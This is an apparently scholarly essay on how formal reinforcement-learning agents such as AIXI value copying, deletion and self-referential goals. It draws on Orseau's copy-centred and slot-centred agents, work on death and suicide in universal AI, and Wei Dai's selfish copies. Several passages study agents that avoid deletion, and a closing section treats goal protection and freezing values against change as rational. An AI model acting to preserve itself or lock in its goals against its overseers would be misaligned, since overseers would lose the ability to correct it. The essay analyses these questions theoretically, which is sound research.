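When chance is involved, philosophers disagree about whether the formula's method is right. Suppose the agent stays in slot 1 and a fair coin, which nobody sees, decides whether slot 2 also gets a copy. Slot 1 is certain to hold an agent with this history and slot 2 has a 0.5 probability of holding one, so the formula gives 2/3 to slot 1 and 1/3 to slot 2. The other method first gives each side of the coin 1/2, then divides the half for "copied" equally between the two slots, so slot 2 gets only 1/4.

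An agent that cares about all its copies also needs to weight them. The simplest rule would be to add up all their rewards, but the total may be infinite. Suppose that the number of copies doubles at every step, each copy receives a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. At the k-th step from now there are 2^k copies, and discounting multiplies each reward by 0.9^(k−1). The step therefore contributes

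2^k × 0.9^(k−1) = 2 × 1.8^(k−1)

This is 2 at the first step, 3.6 at the second and about 397 at the tenth, so the sum diverges. If another action gave every copy a reward of 2 per step, its total would also be infinite, so the agent could not prefer it. Discounting keeps the value finite only if it shrinks rewards faster than the copies multiply, which here requires γ below 1/2.

Orseau therefore gives the copy in slot j this weight:

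P^ij(h, a) = μ(i copied to j | h, a) / Σ_k μ(i copied to k | h, a)

When nothing is random, each direct copy gets an equal share, which is 1 divided by the size of the copy set. In the doubling example, each agent at step k has a weight of 1/2^k. Step k now contributes 0.9^(k−1), and the total is 10, the same as for one agent that is never copied. Orseau calls the choice of equal weights arbitrary. In the slides for his conference talk, he offers two readings that give the same numbers. Either the agent cares about all its direct copies equally, or it expects to become one of them and doesn't know which.

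### The copy-centred agent

The copy-centred agent combines the two formulas:

V^cpy(h, a) = Σ_i P^i(h) · Σ_j P^ij(h, a) · Σ_o μ(i copied to j, j observes o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ·V^cpy(h a o) ]

The agent estimates its present slot, weights the copies it will have, and averages their rewards. The last term doesn't use the initial slot estimate. The agent may know its slot now, but if its successors won't know theirs, a correct forecast has to account for them choosing without that information.

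The probability of being copied appears in the weights and again inside the last sum. Without the probability in the sum, the agent would ignore the risk of deletion. If an agent has a 50% chance of surviving in one slot and a 50% chance of disappearing, the only possible copy has a weight of 1, and the probability in the sum halves the value.

However, using the probability twice has an odd side effect. Suppose that in the coin toss example every copy receives a reward of 1. The weights are 1/1.5 = 2/3 for slot 1 and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 for slot 2. The formula then halves the slot 2 term again because that copy may not exist, so the next reward is worth 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The agent would therefore prefer a sure reward of 1 without the coin toss, even though every copy gets 1 whichever way the coin lands. This looks like an accident of the formula, and averaging over the copies separately for each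 result of the toss would remove it.

What the copies can see also affects how much each line of descent counts. Suppose an agent becomes two, in slots 1 and 2. A step later, the agent in slot 2 becomes three, making four in total. The agent in slot 1 then receives a reward of 12, and the others receive nothing. If the first two copies see lights of different colours, the one in slot 1 has a weight of 1/2 from then on, and the original values the arrangement at 6, without discounting. If all the copies see the same things until the reward arrives, each of the four has a 1/4 chance of being in slot 1, and the value is 3. The original would therefore give up as much as 3 in reward to have the coloured lights installed, even though seeing them brings no reward.

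### Two slot-centred agents

The static slot-centred agent cares about one slot, chosen in advance:

V^sta,i(h, a) = Σ_o μ(i copied to i, i observes o | h, a, always in i so far) · [ r(o) + γ·V^sta,i(h a o) ]

Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose owner doesn't care about the balance of any other account. All the agent's copies care about that same slot, even those elsewhere. The formula counts only futures in which the agent has never left the slot. Otherwise the agent would have to predict what other agents do when they arrive there, which the ban on interaction was meant to avoid. A copy that learned it was in another slot would value every action at 0.

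The dynamic slot-centred agent cares about whichever slot it is in now. It estimates its slot and averages over the possibilities:

V^dyn(h, a) = Σ_i P^i(h) · V^dyn,i(h, a)

V^dyn,i(h, a) = Σ_o μ(i copied to i, i observes o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ·V^dyn,i(h a o, a*) ]

Here a* is the action the future agent will take, the one with the highest V^dyn after the new observation. The present agent scores that action by what it does for slot i, even if the future agent chose it for another reason.

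A small example separates the three agents. An agent knows that it is in slot 1. The environment copies it to slots 1 and 2, and both agents see the same observation, with no reward. At the next step slot 1 pays 10 and slot 2 pays nothing, and that is the end. With γ at 0.9, the values are:

| Agent | Before copying | After copying, in either slot |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 5 |
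| Static, slot 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |
| Dynamic | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 5 |

For the first two agents, the value rises slightly because the payment is one step closer. For the dynamic agent, it falls from 9 to 5. Before copying, the agent cared about slot 1 and knew that slot 1 would pay. Afterwards, each copy cares about its own slot and thinks there is only an even chance that it is slot 1.

### A successor with a different aim

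The drop matters once the copies have something to decide. Suppose that after copying, each of them can choose between two actions:

| Action | Reward in slot 1 | Reward in slot 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Copy-centred copies choose Y and static copies that care about slot 1 choose X, in both cases as their original wanted. The static copy in slot 2 gets nothing for choosing X and can't help slot 1, since agents don't interact. Dynamic copies choose Y because it has the better average over the slots they might be in, but their original wanted X. The original knows this in advance, so it values its future at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, instead of the 9 it would be worth if its successors shared its aim.

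So the dynamic agent fails to preserve its goal even though the copying worked correctly. Both copies have the original's program, memory and value function. But the function refers to "the slot I am in", and copying has changed what the agent knows about that slot. The original would give up as much as 2.7 for an observation that told the copies their slot numbers, because the copy in slot 1 would then choose X. It would give up as much for successors with the static goal of serving slot 1. It isn't even reflectively consistent in Yudkowsky's sense, because it disapproves of a successor that thinks as it does.

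The agent can't act on all of these preferences. The framework's general definition allows an agent to write itself a new program, but the agents for which Orseau defines the value functions always pass on their policy unchanged. They can only choose actions that lead to fewer copies or more informative observations. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues had more control because it chose its successor's utility function, whereas Orseau's agents can't choose how copying changes their aim.

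Orseau designed all three value functions to be time-consistent, meaning that an agent takes the action it predicts it will take. The dynamic agent passes this test because it expects its copies to choose Y and they do. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) similarly attributes time inconsistency to bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own actions. But *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) calls a discount function time-inconsistent if the plans that maximise expected discounted utility change over time. The dynamic agent fails an analogous test because it judges X to be the best plan before copying and Y afterwards, even though it correctly predicts that its copies will choose Y.

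Economists and computer scientists know this kind of conflict from agents whose patience changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) treats such an agent as playing a game against its future selves. The agent knows how its discount factor γ will change and looks for a compromise between the different preferences. That conflict doesn't arise when γ is constant. The dynamic agent's γ is constant, so the disagreement comes entirely from being copied without being told where it is.

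### An environment that contains every history

Each of the three value functions also defines a learning agent that averages over all computable environments of this kind, just as AIXI averages over ordinary ones. Ordinary AIXI can also run in a slot, because it only needs a history to predict from, but its definition doesn't include slots or copies.

One of the environments in that average copies the agent in each slot i to slots i and 2^(t−1) + i at step t. The agent in the old slot then observes 0 and the one in the new slot observes 1. After two steps there are four agents, which have seen 00, 01, 10 and 11. Orseau proves that for any deterministic single-agent environment with observations 0 and 1, exactly one slot at every step has a history that fits that environment. This is because the single-agent environment would answer the matching agent's next action with either 0 or 1, and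 exactly one of the agent's two copies sees that answer. For example, with a suitable code for the moves, one of the agents has a history of playing chess. The proof requires the copying to happen before the observation, because two copies made afterward would have the same history.

To an agent inside the universal environment, this looks like a series of coin tosses. A particular run of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million, but here some agent is certain to see it. Since some agent makes every possible observation, no observation is evidence against the hypothesis that the environment is universal. That hypothesis doesn't help the agent choose an action either, because the same observations occur whatever anyone does.

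Suppose that in this environment observing 1 brings a reward of 1 and observing 0 brings no reward, with γ at 0.9. The copy-centred agent expects an average reward of 1/2 per step, for a discounted total of 5. Both slot-centred agents, starting in slot 1, value the environment at 0, because an agent that stays in its slot observes only zeros.

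## What formal agents choose when offered a move, or a copy followed by deletion

Orseau tested his value functions in a companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), by giving each agent a choice. At every step the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or accept an offer for a reward of R. The paper considers two kinds of offer:

- Move: the agent goes to the next slot and receives R there.
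- Copy-then-delete: a copy starts up in the next slot and receives R. The original stays in its slot and receives 0. One step later the environment deletes the original, whatever it does in the meantime.

R is always positive and R′ is never negative. Orseau explains the idea behind the test in his conference slides. If a rational agent refuses a reward because of some side effect, he concludes that the side effect doesn't preserve the agent's identity, meaning that the agent that would collect the reward is not the one making the choice.

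His eight propositions give these answers:

| Agent | Accepts a move | Accepts copy-then-delete |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred, knows the environment | If R > R′ (Prop. 1) | If R > R′(2−γ)/(1−γ) (Prop. 4) |
| Slot-centred, knows the environment | Never, if R′ > 0 (Prop. 2) | Never, if R′ > 0 (Prop. 5) |
| Ordinary AIXI, after suitable experience | If R > R′ (Prop. 3) | If R > R′ (Prop. 6) |
| Copy-centred, learning | – | As in Prop. 4, if it knows the copying rules (Prop. 7) |
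| Static slot-centred, learning | – | If it has always accepted before and R = R′ (Prop. 8) |

### The move

For the copy-centred agent, moving is worth R + γV and staying is worth R′ + γV. V is the value of everything that follows, which is the same in both cases because later offers and rewards don't depend on the slot. So the agent moves whenever R is greater than R′.

The slot-centred agent would receive nothing in its own slot after a move, so it values moving at 0 and staying at R′ or more. It would turn down a reward of a million to go on collecting 0.01. The static and dynamic versions make the same choice here, but they would react differently to being forcibly moved from slot 1 to slot 2. The dynamic agent would refuse to leave slot 2, even to return to slot 1, while the static agent would value everything at 0.

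Ordinary AIXI knows nothing about slots. It can learn that one action brings R′ and the other brings R, which is what it would also see in a simple environment with one agent and no copying. The proof of Proposition 3 divides the environments that fit AIXI's history into two groups. Those with total weight w will never produce different observations from the simple environment, whatever AIXI does. The rest, with total weight v, would differ from it after some series of actions. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the rest can add at most v/(1−γ) to the value of staying. AIXI is therefore sure to move if

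R > R′ + (v/w) · 1/(1−γ)

If γ is 0.9 and v is a thousandth of w, a difference of more than 0.01 is enough. A long enough history can make v/w as small as we like if it rules out the most likely alternatives. The proposition guarantees only that such a history exists, so it applies to an AIXI with the right experience, not to one that has just started.

### The price of a short-lived copy

In copy-then-delete, the copy-centred agent counts both agents as its future and gives each a weight of 1/2. They receive different rewards, so each can tell which one it is. The original receives 0 and then disappears, so its half of the future is worth nothing. The copy receives R and then gets the same offer again. If V is now the value of always accepting,

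V = ½(R + γV) + ½ · 0

V(1 − γ/2) = R/2

V = R/(2−γ)

Always staying is worth R′/(1−γ). Each new offer is the same whatever the agent did before, so the best policy is either to accept every time or never to accept. Accepting is better if

R/(2−γ) > R′/(1−γ), or R > R′ · (2−γ)/(1−γ)

| Discount factor γ | R must be more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × R′ |
| 0.9 | 11 × R′ |
| 0.99 | 101 × R′ |

The factor is easier to understand when written as 1 + 1/(1−γ). Suppose that γ is 0.9 and R′ is 1, so staying from then on is worth 10. If the agent accepts once, it gains R − 1 in the copy's half of the future, but in the original's half it loses the 10 it would have earned by staying. The gain must exceed the loss, so R must be more than 11. A more patient agent values the lost future more, so it needs a larger R to accept.

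Accepting repeatedly is worth little for the same reason. The surviving line's weight halves with each copy, so after ten copies it is less than a thousandth. Always accepting is worth at most R, the amount of a single payment, however patient the agent is.

The equation for V also describes a lone agent that has an even chance of dying each time it accepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) works through such a case. One action safely gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Each step of delay halves a reward's weight, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. This agrees with Orseau's condition, which requires a factor of 3 when γ is 1/2, so a reward of 2 is too low. The copy-centred agent knows that one of its two successors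 will survive, but it values the offer as if a coin toss decided whether it lives.

Shortening the time that both agents exist doesn't reduce the extra reward needed for the agent to choose copying followed by deletion. If the environment deletes the original after a millisecond instead of a day, the original's half of the future still loses everything it would have earned, so the extra reward must still be worth as much as a whole future of staying. But with no overlap, the operation is a move, and any extra reward is enough. It is hard to see why a millisecond of overlap should matter so much, which is a reason to re-examine the weights.

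### Adding instead of averaging

Orseau gave the copies weights that add up to 1 because a plain sum can be infinite when copies multiply. In copy-then-delete they don't multiply. At most two agents exist at any time, and one of them is about to disappear. Adding their values therefore gives a finite result:

V = (R + γV) + 0

V = R/(1−γ)

This exceeds R′/(1−γ) whenever R is greater than R′, the same condition as for a move. The environment and the rewards are unchanged, so the factor of 11 comes entirely from the averaging rule.

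Under other kinds of averaging, the agent accepts for a smaller R. Suppose the agent averages, at each step, over whichever of its copies exist at that step. If it accepts once, the first step brings an average of R/2. From then on, only the copy exists, so its reward counts in full. The total is R/2 + γR′/(1−γ). This exceeds R′/(1−γ) if R is more than 2R′, whatever the value of γ. Under Orseau's rule, the deleted original keeps its half of the weight forever, so the R needed for the agent to accept rises with γ.

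Adding has a drawback when both agents survive. The next table gives the lowest reward at which each agent would accept a single offer, if γ is 0.9 and every surviving agent earns 1 per step afterwards. As before, an original that stays in its slot earns 0 during the copying step.

| How the agent counts | Move | Copy, and both survive | Copy-then-delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau's average over direct copies | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 11 |
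| Average over the copies that exist at each step | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 2 |
| Sum over all copies | Above 1 | Accepts for nothing | Above 1 |
| Own slot only | Never | Never | Never |

The agent that adds up its copies' rewards would accept the lasting copy without any payment, because it values two agents earning 1 per step twice as much as one. It therefore has a reason to make as many copies as it can.

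Choosing among these rules means choosing a goal, and knowing more about the copies wouldn't settle the choice. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives a similar example with bets. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping person and destroys the original body, and the copies then have to place a bet. The best bet depends on whether they want the largest total winnings for all five or care more about the winnings of heavier copies. In the second case, they bet as if each of them were more likely to be a heavier copy, although only their goal differs from the first case.

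### Why AIXI never expects deletion

Ordinary AIXI accepts copy-then-delete on the same terms as a move, because the agent that receives each new offer has the same history in both cases. Suppose it has accepted 20 times and received R each time. With copy-then-delete, the environment has deleted 20 originals, but the surviving agent remembers 20 rewards and no deletions, so it concludes that accepting brings R.

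Each original sees evidence that something is wrong, because it expected R and received 0. But it has only one step left and can't pass the information on. Orseau compares this to an "anthropic effect", since the agent that makes the next choice is always one that survived the earlier rounds of copying. AIXI is right to expect that an agent with its memories will receive R, but its model leaves out the other agent with the same memories.

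AIXI has a related problem even when it isn't copied. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but doesn't try to predict them, so it would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

Orseau expects the learning versions of his own agents to behave much like AIXI at first, because their observations give them no information about copying. He therefore restricts the environments they consider to those that follow the copy-then-delete rules, with the same R and R′, and differ only in which slots the agents occupy. Slot numbers don't matter to the copy-centred agent, so its learning version now behaves exactly like the version that knows the environment. If γ is 0.9, learning the rules should raise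 the reward it requires from just above R′ to 11 times R′, although its goal hasn't changed.

### Identity by habit

Given the same information, the static slot-centred agent plans as if it were still in slot 1. It can't see which slot it is in, and its value function counts only futures in which it has never left slot 1.

Suppose that R and R′ are equal, so the rewards don't favour either action. Suppose also that somebody forces the agent, from the first step, to follow a fixed policy such as always accepting. Orseau proves that if the agent is forced for long enough, it will keep following the policy forever once it is free to choose.

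Let W be the total weight of the environments that keep the agent in slot 1 for as long as it follows the policy. At least one of these, with weight u, sends it to another slot as soon as it does anything else. There are also environments that have kept it in slot 1 so far but will remove it at some later step, even if it sticks to the policy. Each of these drops out of the calculation when that step has passed, so their total weight eventually falls below any number ε. Then:

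- Following the policy is worth at least W · R/(1−γ).
- Departing from it is worth less than (W − u + ε) · R/(1−γ).

Once ε is smaller than u, the agent will keep to the policy. For example, if W is 0.5, u is 0.01, ε is 0.001, R is 1 and γ is 0.9, following the policy is worth at least 5 and departing from it is worth less than 4.91. The gap is small, and the proposition covers only equal rewards, so a modest bonus for departing might be enough to change the agent's choice.

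The agent can be wrong about where it is. In the true environment, an agent that has accepted 1,000 times is in slot 1,001, having left slot 1 at the first step. Its goal is still to serve slot 1, but it can no longer do anything to achieve that. If it had known the environment and had a free choice, it would have refused the first offer.

Orseau's slides illustrate this with a person who goes to sleep in a grey room. During the night, a machine duplicates the sleeper and takes the left copy to a blue room and the right copy to a red room. The copy in the blue room wakes up and gets $100,000, and the copy in the red room dies painlessly. Would the person agree to this? Would they agree if somebody had already forced the procedure on them for 1,000 nights, without payment, and they had woken up in the blue room every time? Would they still agree if the left copy were going to the red room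 the next night? A person who cares equally about both copies has no reason to mind the swap, but someone who has come to identify with the left copy would refuse.

### Deletion as missing probability

Copy-then-delete always leaves a survivor. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the deletion of an agent that has no copies. In an ordinary model of an environment, the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to 1. In some of the models that AIXI uses they add up to less, because no algorithm can pick out all the programs that will stop producing percepts. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount as the probability that the agent dies:

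L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e μ(e | h, a)

If there are two possible percepts, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a 0.1 chance of receiving nothing. It needs a percept to choose its next action, so without one the interaction ends. Martin and colleagues prove that, for a value-maximising agent, the interaction ending is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step while it lives, and γ is 0.9, so living forever is worth 8 and dying is worth 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −2 but dying is still worth 0, so an agent that knows its environment will choose to die. In general, such an agent avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and seeks it if they are all negative.

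Orseau's formulas also give deletion a value of 0, so shifting the rewards can overturn his results too. For example, suppose an agent gets a single offer of copy-then-delete, with γ = 0.9, R′ = 1 and R = 2, and every surviving agent stays where it is afterward. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes R′ to −2 and R to −1, and the original now receives −3 before its deletion.

| How the agent counts | Stay, accept: original rewards | Stay, accept: after subtracting 3 | Change in choice |
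|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau's average | 10, 5.5 | −20, −11 | Refuses → accepts |
| Sum over all copies | 10, 11 | −20, −22 | Accepts → refuses |
| Own slot only | 10, 0 | −20, −3 | Refuses → accepts |

All three agents choose differently when rewards are negative. Deletion now lets the agent that uses Orseau's average and the slot-centred agent escape a bad future. The agent that adds now has a reason to avoid an extra copy, because it brings an extra negative reward. The slot-centred agent would also accept a move, since leaving its slot is worth 0 and staying is worth −20. The copy-centred agent's rule for a move still holds, because exactly one agent exists whichever action it chooses. Most of Orseau's results therefore depend on his requirement that rewards not be negative.

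Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety mechanism, because an agent would destroy itself once it became able to, before it could improve itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. Copying creates another difficulty. A slot-centred agent gains nothing by stopping its duplicates, so each duplicate would have to find its own way to self-destruct.

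They also show that AIXI becomes overconfident about its own survival. Suppose each step carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI starts out giving equal weight to this environment and to a safe one that otherwise looks the same. The probability of surviving 20 steps is about 0.12 in the risky environment and 1 in the safe one. If AIXI survives them, only about 11% of the weight it gives the two environments is on the risky one, although the next step is just as dangerous. As it keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk approaches zero. However, AIXI gets this misleading evidence only by taking risks, so if it never jumps off a cliff, it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. A lone agent needs luck to survive 20 dangerous steps, but copy-then-delete always leaves a survivor to conclude wrongly that the risk is low.

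Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death. A model may have stopped making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that such gaps tend to match the real chance of dying. They propose treating the gap as complete ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 for ever, so the values don't change. If rewards are between −1 and 0, the worst case is −1 for ever, which is worth −10 when γ is 0.9. The agent that earns −0.2 per step would then prefer to live, since living is worth −2. On this reading, the shift in rewards no longer makes death attractive, though Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

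### Whether refusal is a test of identity

The copy-centred agent is a counterexample to the idea behind Orseau's test. With γ at 0.9, it refuses copy-then-delete even for five times its usual reward, although it counts both agents as its own future and would move to the same slot for the smallest increase in reward. It refuses because deletion would cut one of its two futures short. Acceptance can also be misleading. AIXI accepts because it doesn't account for the other agent, and the slot-centred agent accepts when all the rewards are negative enough.

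The propositions also don't test whether an agent would protect its goal, because these agents always pass on their policy unchanged. The propositions assume unlimited computing power and exact copies that don't interact. Wyeth has defined a version of AIXI that learns from its own actions as well as its observations. He expects this to change how it plays against copies of itself, but hasn't yet studied those games.

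Orseau's agents need a rule for combining the rewards of two agents because they maximize only reward. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, which can depend on anything in the agent's history. But a history still belongs to one agent, so these utility functions would need a similar rule after copying. A goal about the world may not need one. For example, a chess robot whose only goal is that games are won would accept being copied and then deleted whenever this led to more wins.

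## Goals that say "me" and what copying does to them

The chess robot's goal stays the same when the robot is copied because the goal doesn't mention the robot. In a comment on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who works on decision theory, imagines an agent whose goal does mention itself. The agent is an egoist, which cares only about its own pleasure, and it is about to become two exact copies. One of them will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

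| The chooser's action | Chooser gets | Other copy gets | Value to the original (average) | Value to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Give | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The original wants the chooser to give, because it counts both copies equally as its future, but the chooser counts only itself and keeps. The original can foresee this, and it would sacrifice up to 0.5 units of its present pleasure for a successor with a different goal. This reverses the standard argument for goal protection, because a successor with an identically worded goal serves the original worse than one with a different goal.

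The result depends on the original weighting both copies equally. If it gives the chooser a weight of w and the other copy 1−w, keeping is worth w and giving is worth 2(1−w), so the original prefers giving only if w is below 2/3. If the original cares only about the copy in its present machine, and knows that this copy will be the chooser, it has no reason to change anything.

It also matters that only one copy has a choice. If both had to choose at once, each would get 1 if both kept and 2 if both gave, so an agent that expects its copy to act as it does would give. In Wei Dai's version the chooser gets nothing back, so expecting its copy to think the same way is no reason to give.

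### What the word "me" refers to

Suppose the units are paperclips and the copies are paperclip maximisers. One copy can either make 1 paperclip at its own bench or have 2 made at the other copy's bench. It chooses the 2, as its original wanted, because a paperclip counts the same in every copy's goal.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains the difference with two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Their beliefs have the same wording but lead to opposed preferences. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, the wording would differ too. Armstrong adds that a goal can be about the agents' own wellbeing and still be the same in every copy. Copies that want the highest total or average wellbeing agree about which outcomes are better. Selfish copies disagree, because each wants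 the gains for itself.

One commenter on Wei Dai's post compares a selfish goal to a file offset, a number that gives the position of data in a computer's storage. The same offset leads to different data on a computer with different files, but it still leads to the same data if someone moves the original computer to another room. Similarly, moving an agent can leave the meaning of "me" unchanged, while copying the agent gives "me" a second meaning. The comparison also explains why the problem is easy to miss. If someone duplicates a computer with all its files, the offset leads to identical data on both machines until someone edits one of the files. The egoist's two copies are also alike until one of them gets a unit of pleasure.

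Agents that share a program therefore do not necessarily share interests. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, at least if an agent's welfare consists in achieving its goals. On that view, deleting the original after a transfer need not harm those interests, because the copy continues its projects. The paper makes an exception for an agent committed to its own survival as one particular running system. An egoist that cares only about its own pleasure belongs with this exception, because deleting one copy ends the pleasure that copy cared about.

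### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai's post asks how a selfish agent could work at all. People seem to care about themselves more than others, yet no baby is born with a detailed description of itself in its brain. He finds three possible designs:

1. The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, as AIXI's does.
2. Its utility depends on the state of the world and never changes. From the start, the utility function includes a description detailed enough to pick out the agent.
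3. Its utility depends on the state of the world but changes with experience. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

With the first design, the chooser perceives only its own pleasure, so it keeps the unit. With the third design, the chooser also keeps the unit, but for a different reason. Before copying, the agent cares about both of its future copies because they share all its observations so far. But when the chooser learns that it is the chooser, it makes an observation that the other copy doesn't, so it stops caring about the other copy. With the second design, the choice depends on whom the description refers to, but the original and the chooser agree on the choice because the description hasn't changed.

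Wei Dai tests the designs with Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment, counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

- Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.
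- After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return.

An updateless agent pays because it chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay. These theories are causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the world.

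In Wei Dai's account, agents of the first and third designs also refuse to pay, although before the toss they would have wanted a successor that pays. They are therefore not reflectively consistent, but agents of the second design are if they use updateless choice.

The answer is less clear for AIXI itself, and commenters on the post disagreed about it. One considers a simplified AIXI that gives equal weight to only two environments, one with heads and one with tails. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it drops the heads environment and refuses to pay. The full AIXI has many programs that predict tails, and some may also predict a reward for paying, so its choice depends on their weights. It also can't represent a predictor that runs a copy of AIXI.

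An agent can refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being selfish. If Omega dealt in paperclips, a paperclip maximiser that updated on seeing tails would also refuse, because the 10,000 paperclips would exist only in a world it now knows isn't real. Yet the same agent would give up 1 paperclip so that its copy could make 2. The copied egoist is a cleaner test of how "me" affects a goal, because both copies really exist.

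### Whether copying or new information causes the change

Wei Dai had earlier compared copying with counterfactual mugging in a discussion of *The I-Less Eye* (2010), a post by rwallace. In the case discussed there, copy A can press a button to be tortured in place of copy B, who would otherwise be tortured for longer. Before copying, a person would want A to press it. Wei Dai expected that a human copy probably wouldn't, but argued that an ideally rational one should. He observed that the coin toss in counterfactual mugging also splits an agent in two, with one version in each possible world. He concluded that the apparent change in values comes from updating on new information, not from copying.

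A small change to the egoist's case supports him. Suppose the two copies already exist, each has an even chance of being the chooser, and somebody asks them to agree on a binding rule before either knows which it will be. A rule of keeping is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to each copy and a rule of giving is worth ½ × 2 = 1, so both vote for giving. Then one learns that it is the chooser and wishes it had voted for keeping. The copying was over before the vote, so only the new information can explain this change in preference.

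Nesov replied that copying creates a problem of its own. Many of people's preferences are about their own future experience. Before a coin toss, a person has one future in each possible world and knows what to want in each. When a single world contains two copies, "my future experience" no longer refers to one thing. Nesov thinks that people's preferences then give no answer, so more careful calculation can't find one. Armstrong also says that selfishness isn't clearly defined for copies, and that psychological and physical versions of it can lead to different decisions.

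Wei Dai and Nesov seem to explain different steps. In the coin toss, the weights of ½ are probabilities, which are the same whatever the agent values. When two copies both exist, the weights come from the agent's goal, and Orseau's list of possible futures shows how many other weights are possible. After the original settles on equal weights, the chooser abandons them because it has new information.

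### How an original could repair its goal

The next table compares some possible goals for the copies by their value to an original that counts both copies equally, if each copy is equally likely to be the chooser.

| Goal of both copies | What the chooser does | Value to the original |
|---|---|---|
| "My pleasure" | Keeps | 0.5 |
| The pleasure of one named copy | Keeps if it is the named copy, gives if not | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75 |
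| The pleasure of both copies | Gives | 1 |

The original could also leave its goal unchanged and bind the copies. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies do have different preferences, so a promise alone may not hold, but Armstrong also mentions stronger methods, such as leaving money in escrow. Suppose the original arranges for the chooser to lose 1.5 units of pleasure if it keeps. Keeping is then worth −0.5 to the chooser and giving is worth 0, so it gives, and nobody has to impose the penalty. This achieves everything a new goal would, but the original has to foresee the choice and needs someone to enforce the arrangement.

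#### Naming one individual

An agent with the serial number 17 could replace "my pleasure" in its goal with "the pleasure of number 17". Its copy, number 18, would then also pursue 17's pleasure, and the two would never disagree about which outcome is better. A commenter on Wei Dai's post points out that caring about one individual works well for an agent that is not that individual. For example, if a robot butler's goal is to look after Anna, its copy will look after her too.

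For an egoist, the repair only half works, as the table shows, because the original used to count both copies and now serves only one. It also makes the goal fragile. If number 17 stops running, as it would in copy-then-delete, number 18 is a perfect copy with nothing left to work for. Orseau's static slot-centred agent has the same weakness when it learns that it has left its slot.

The name must also refer to something outside the agent's program and memory, because an exact copy shares those. The same problem arises in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which proposes a way to infer preferences from physical structures. If the utility function applies to the whole history of the world, any preference a structure has about itself also applies to every identical structure. A serial number or a location avoids this, but the number works only while somebody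 keeps track of which agent has it, and the location only while the agent stays there.

#### Counting every descendant

The best result in the table comes from a goal that covers both copies, and an original agent that expects more copying could extend that goal to all its descendants. But if the goal is worded as "the pleasure of my descendants", each copy will pursue only the pleasure of its own descendants, and the original problem recurs one generation later. The goal has to name a fixed ancestor, for example "the descendants of the agent that was running in this machine at noon on Monday", with the machine's name in place of "this machine".

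The agents then need a way to recognise one another. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses agents that treat every instance of their own program as part of themselves. They think this could keep clones aligned, but warn that such agents may accept intruders. In the egoist's case, an outsider that passed as the other copy would collect the 2 units, and the original's real descendants would get nothing. A stricter check lowers this risk but may shut out a real descendant that has learned a lot since it was copied.

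This repair also leaves open whether the agent should sum or average its descendants' happiness, and an agent that averages may refuse to make a descendant that would be less happy than the rest.

#### Freezing or rewinding

An agent of Wei Dai's third design loses concern for others as it makes observations, so it could stop the process by fixing its values at some moment. What it then cares about depends on the moment it chooses:

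| Values taken from | Whom the agent cares about | What it does as the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Before its first observation | Everyone | Gives |
| Just before copying | Everyone with the same observations so far, including both copies | Gives |
| After learning that it is the chooser | Only those who have learned the same, which leaves out the other copy | Keeps |

Wei Dai thinks an artificial agent of this type would freeze its present values, since those values favor doing so. If it freezes them before copying, it solves the egoist's problem. If it waits until after copying, when it is the copy that chooses, it protects the selfish values instead, and the other copy again can't count on it. The standard argument for goal protection supports the freeze in both cases, so when the agent freezes its values matters more than how its goal is worded.

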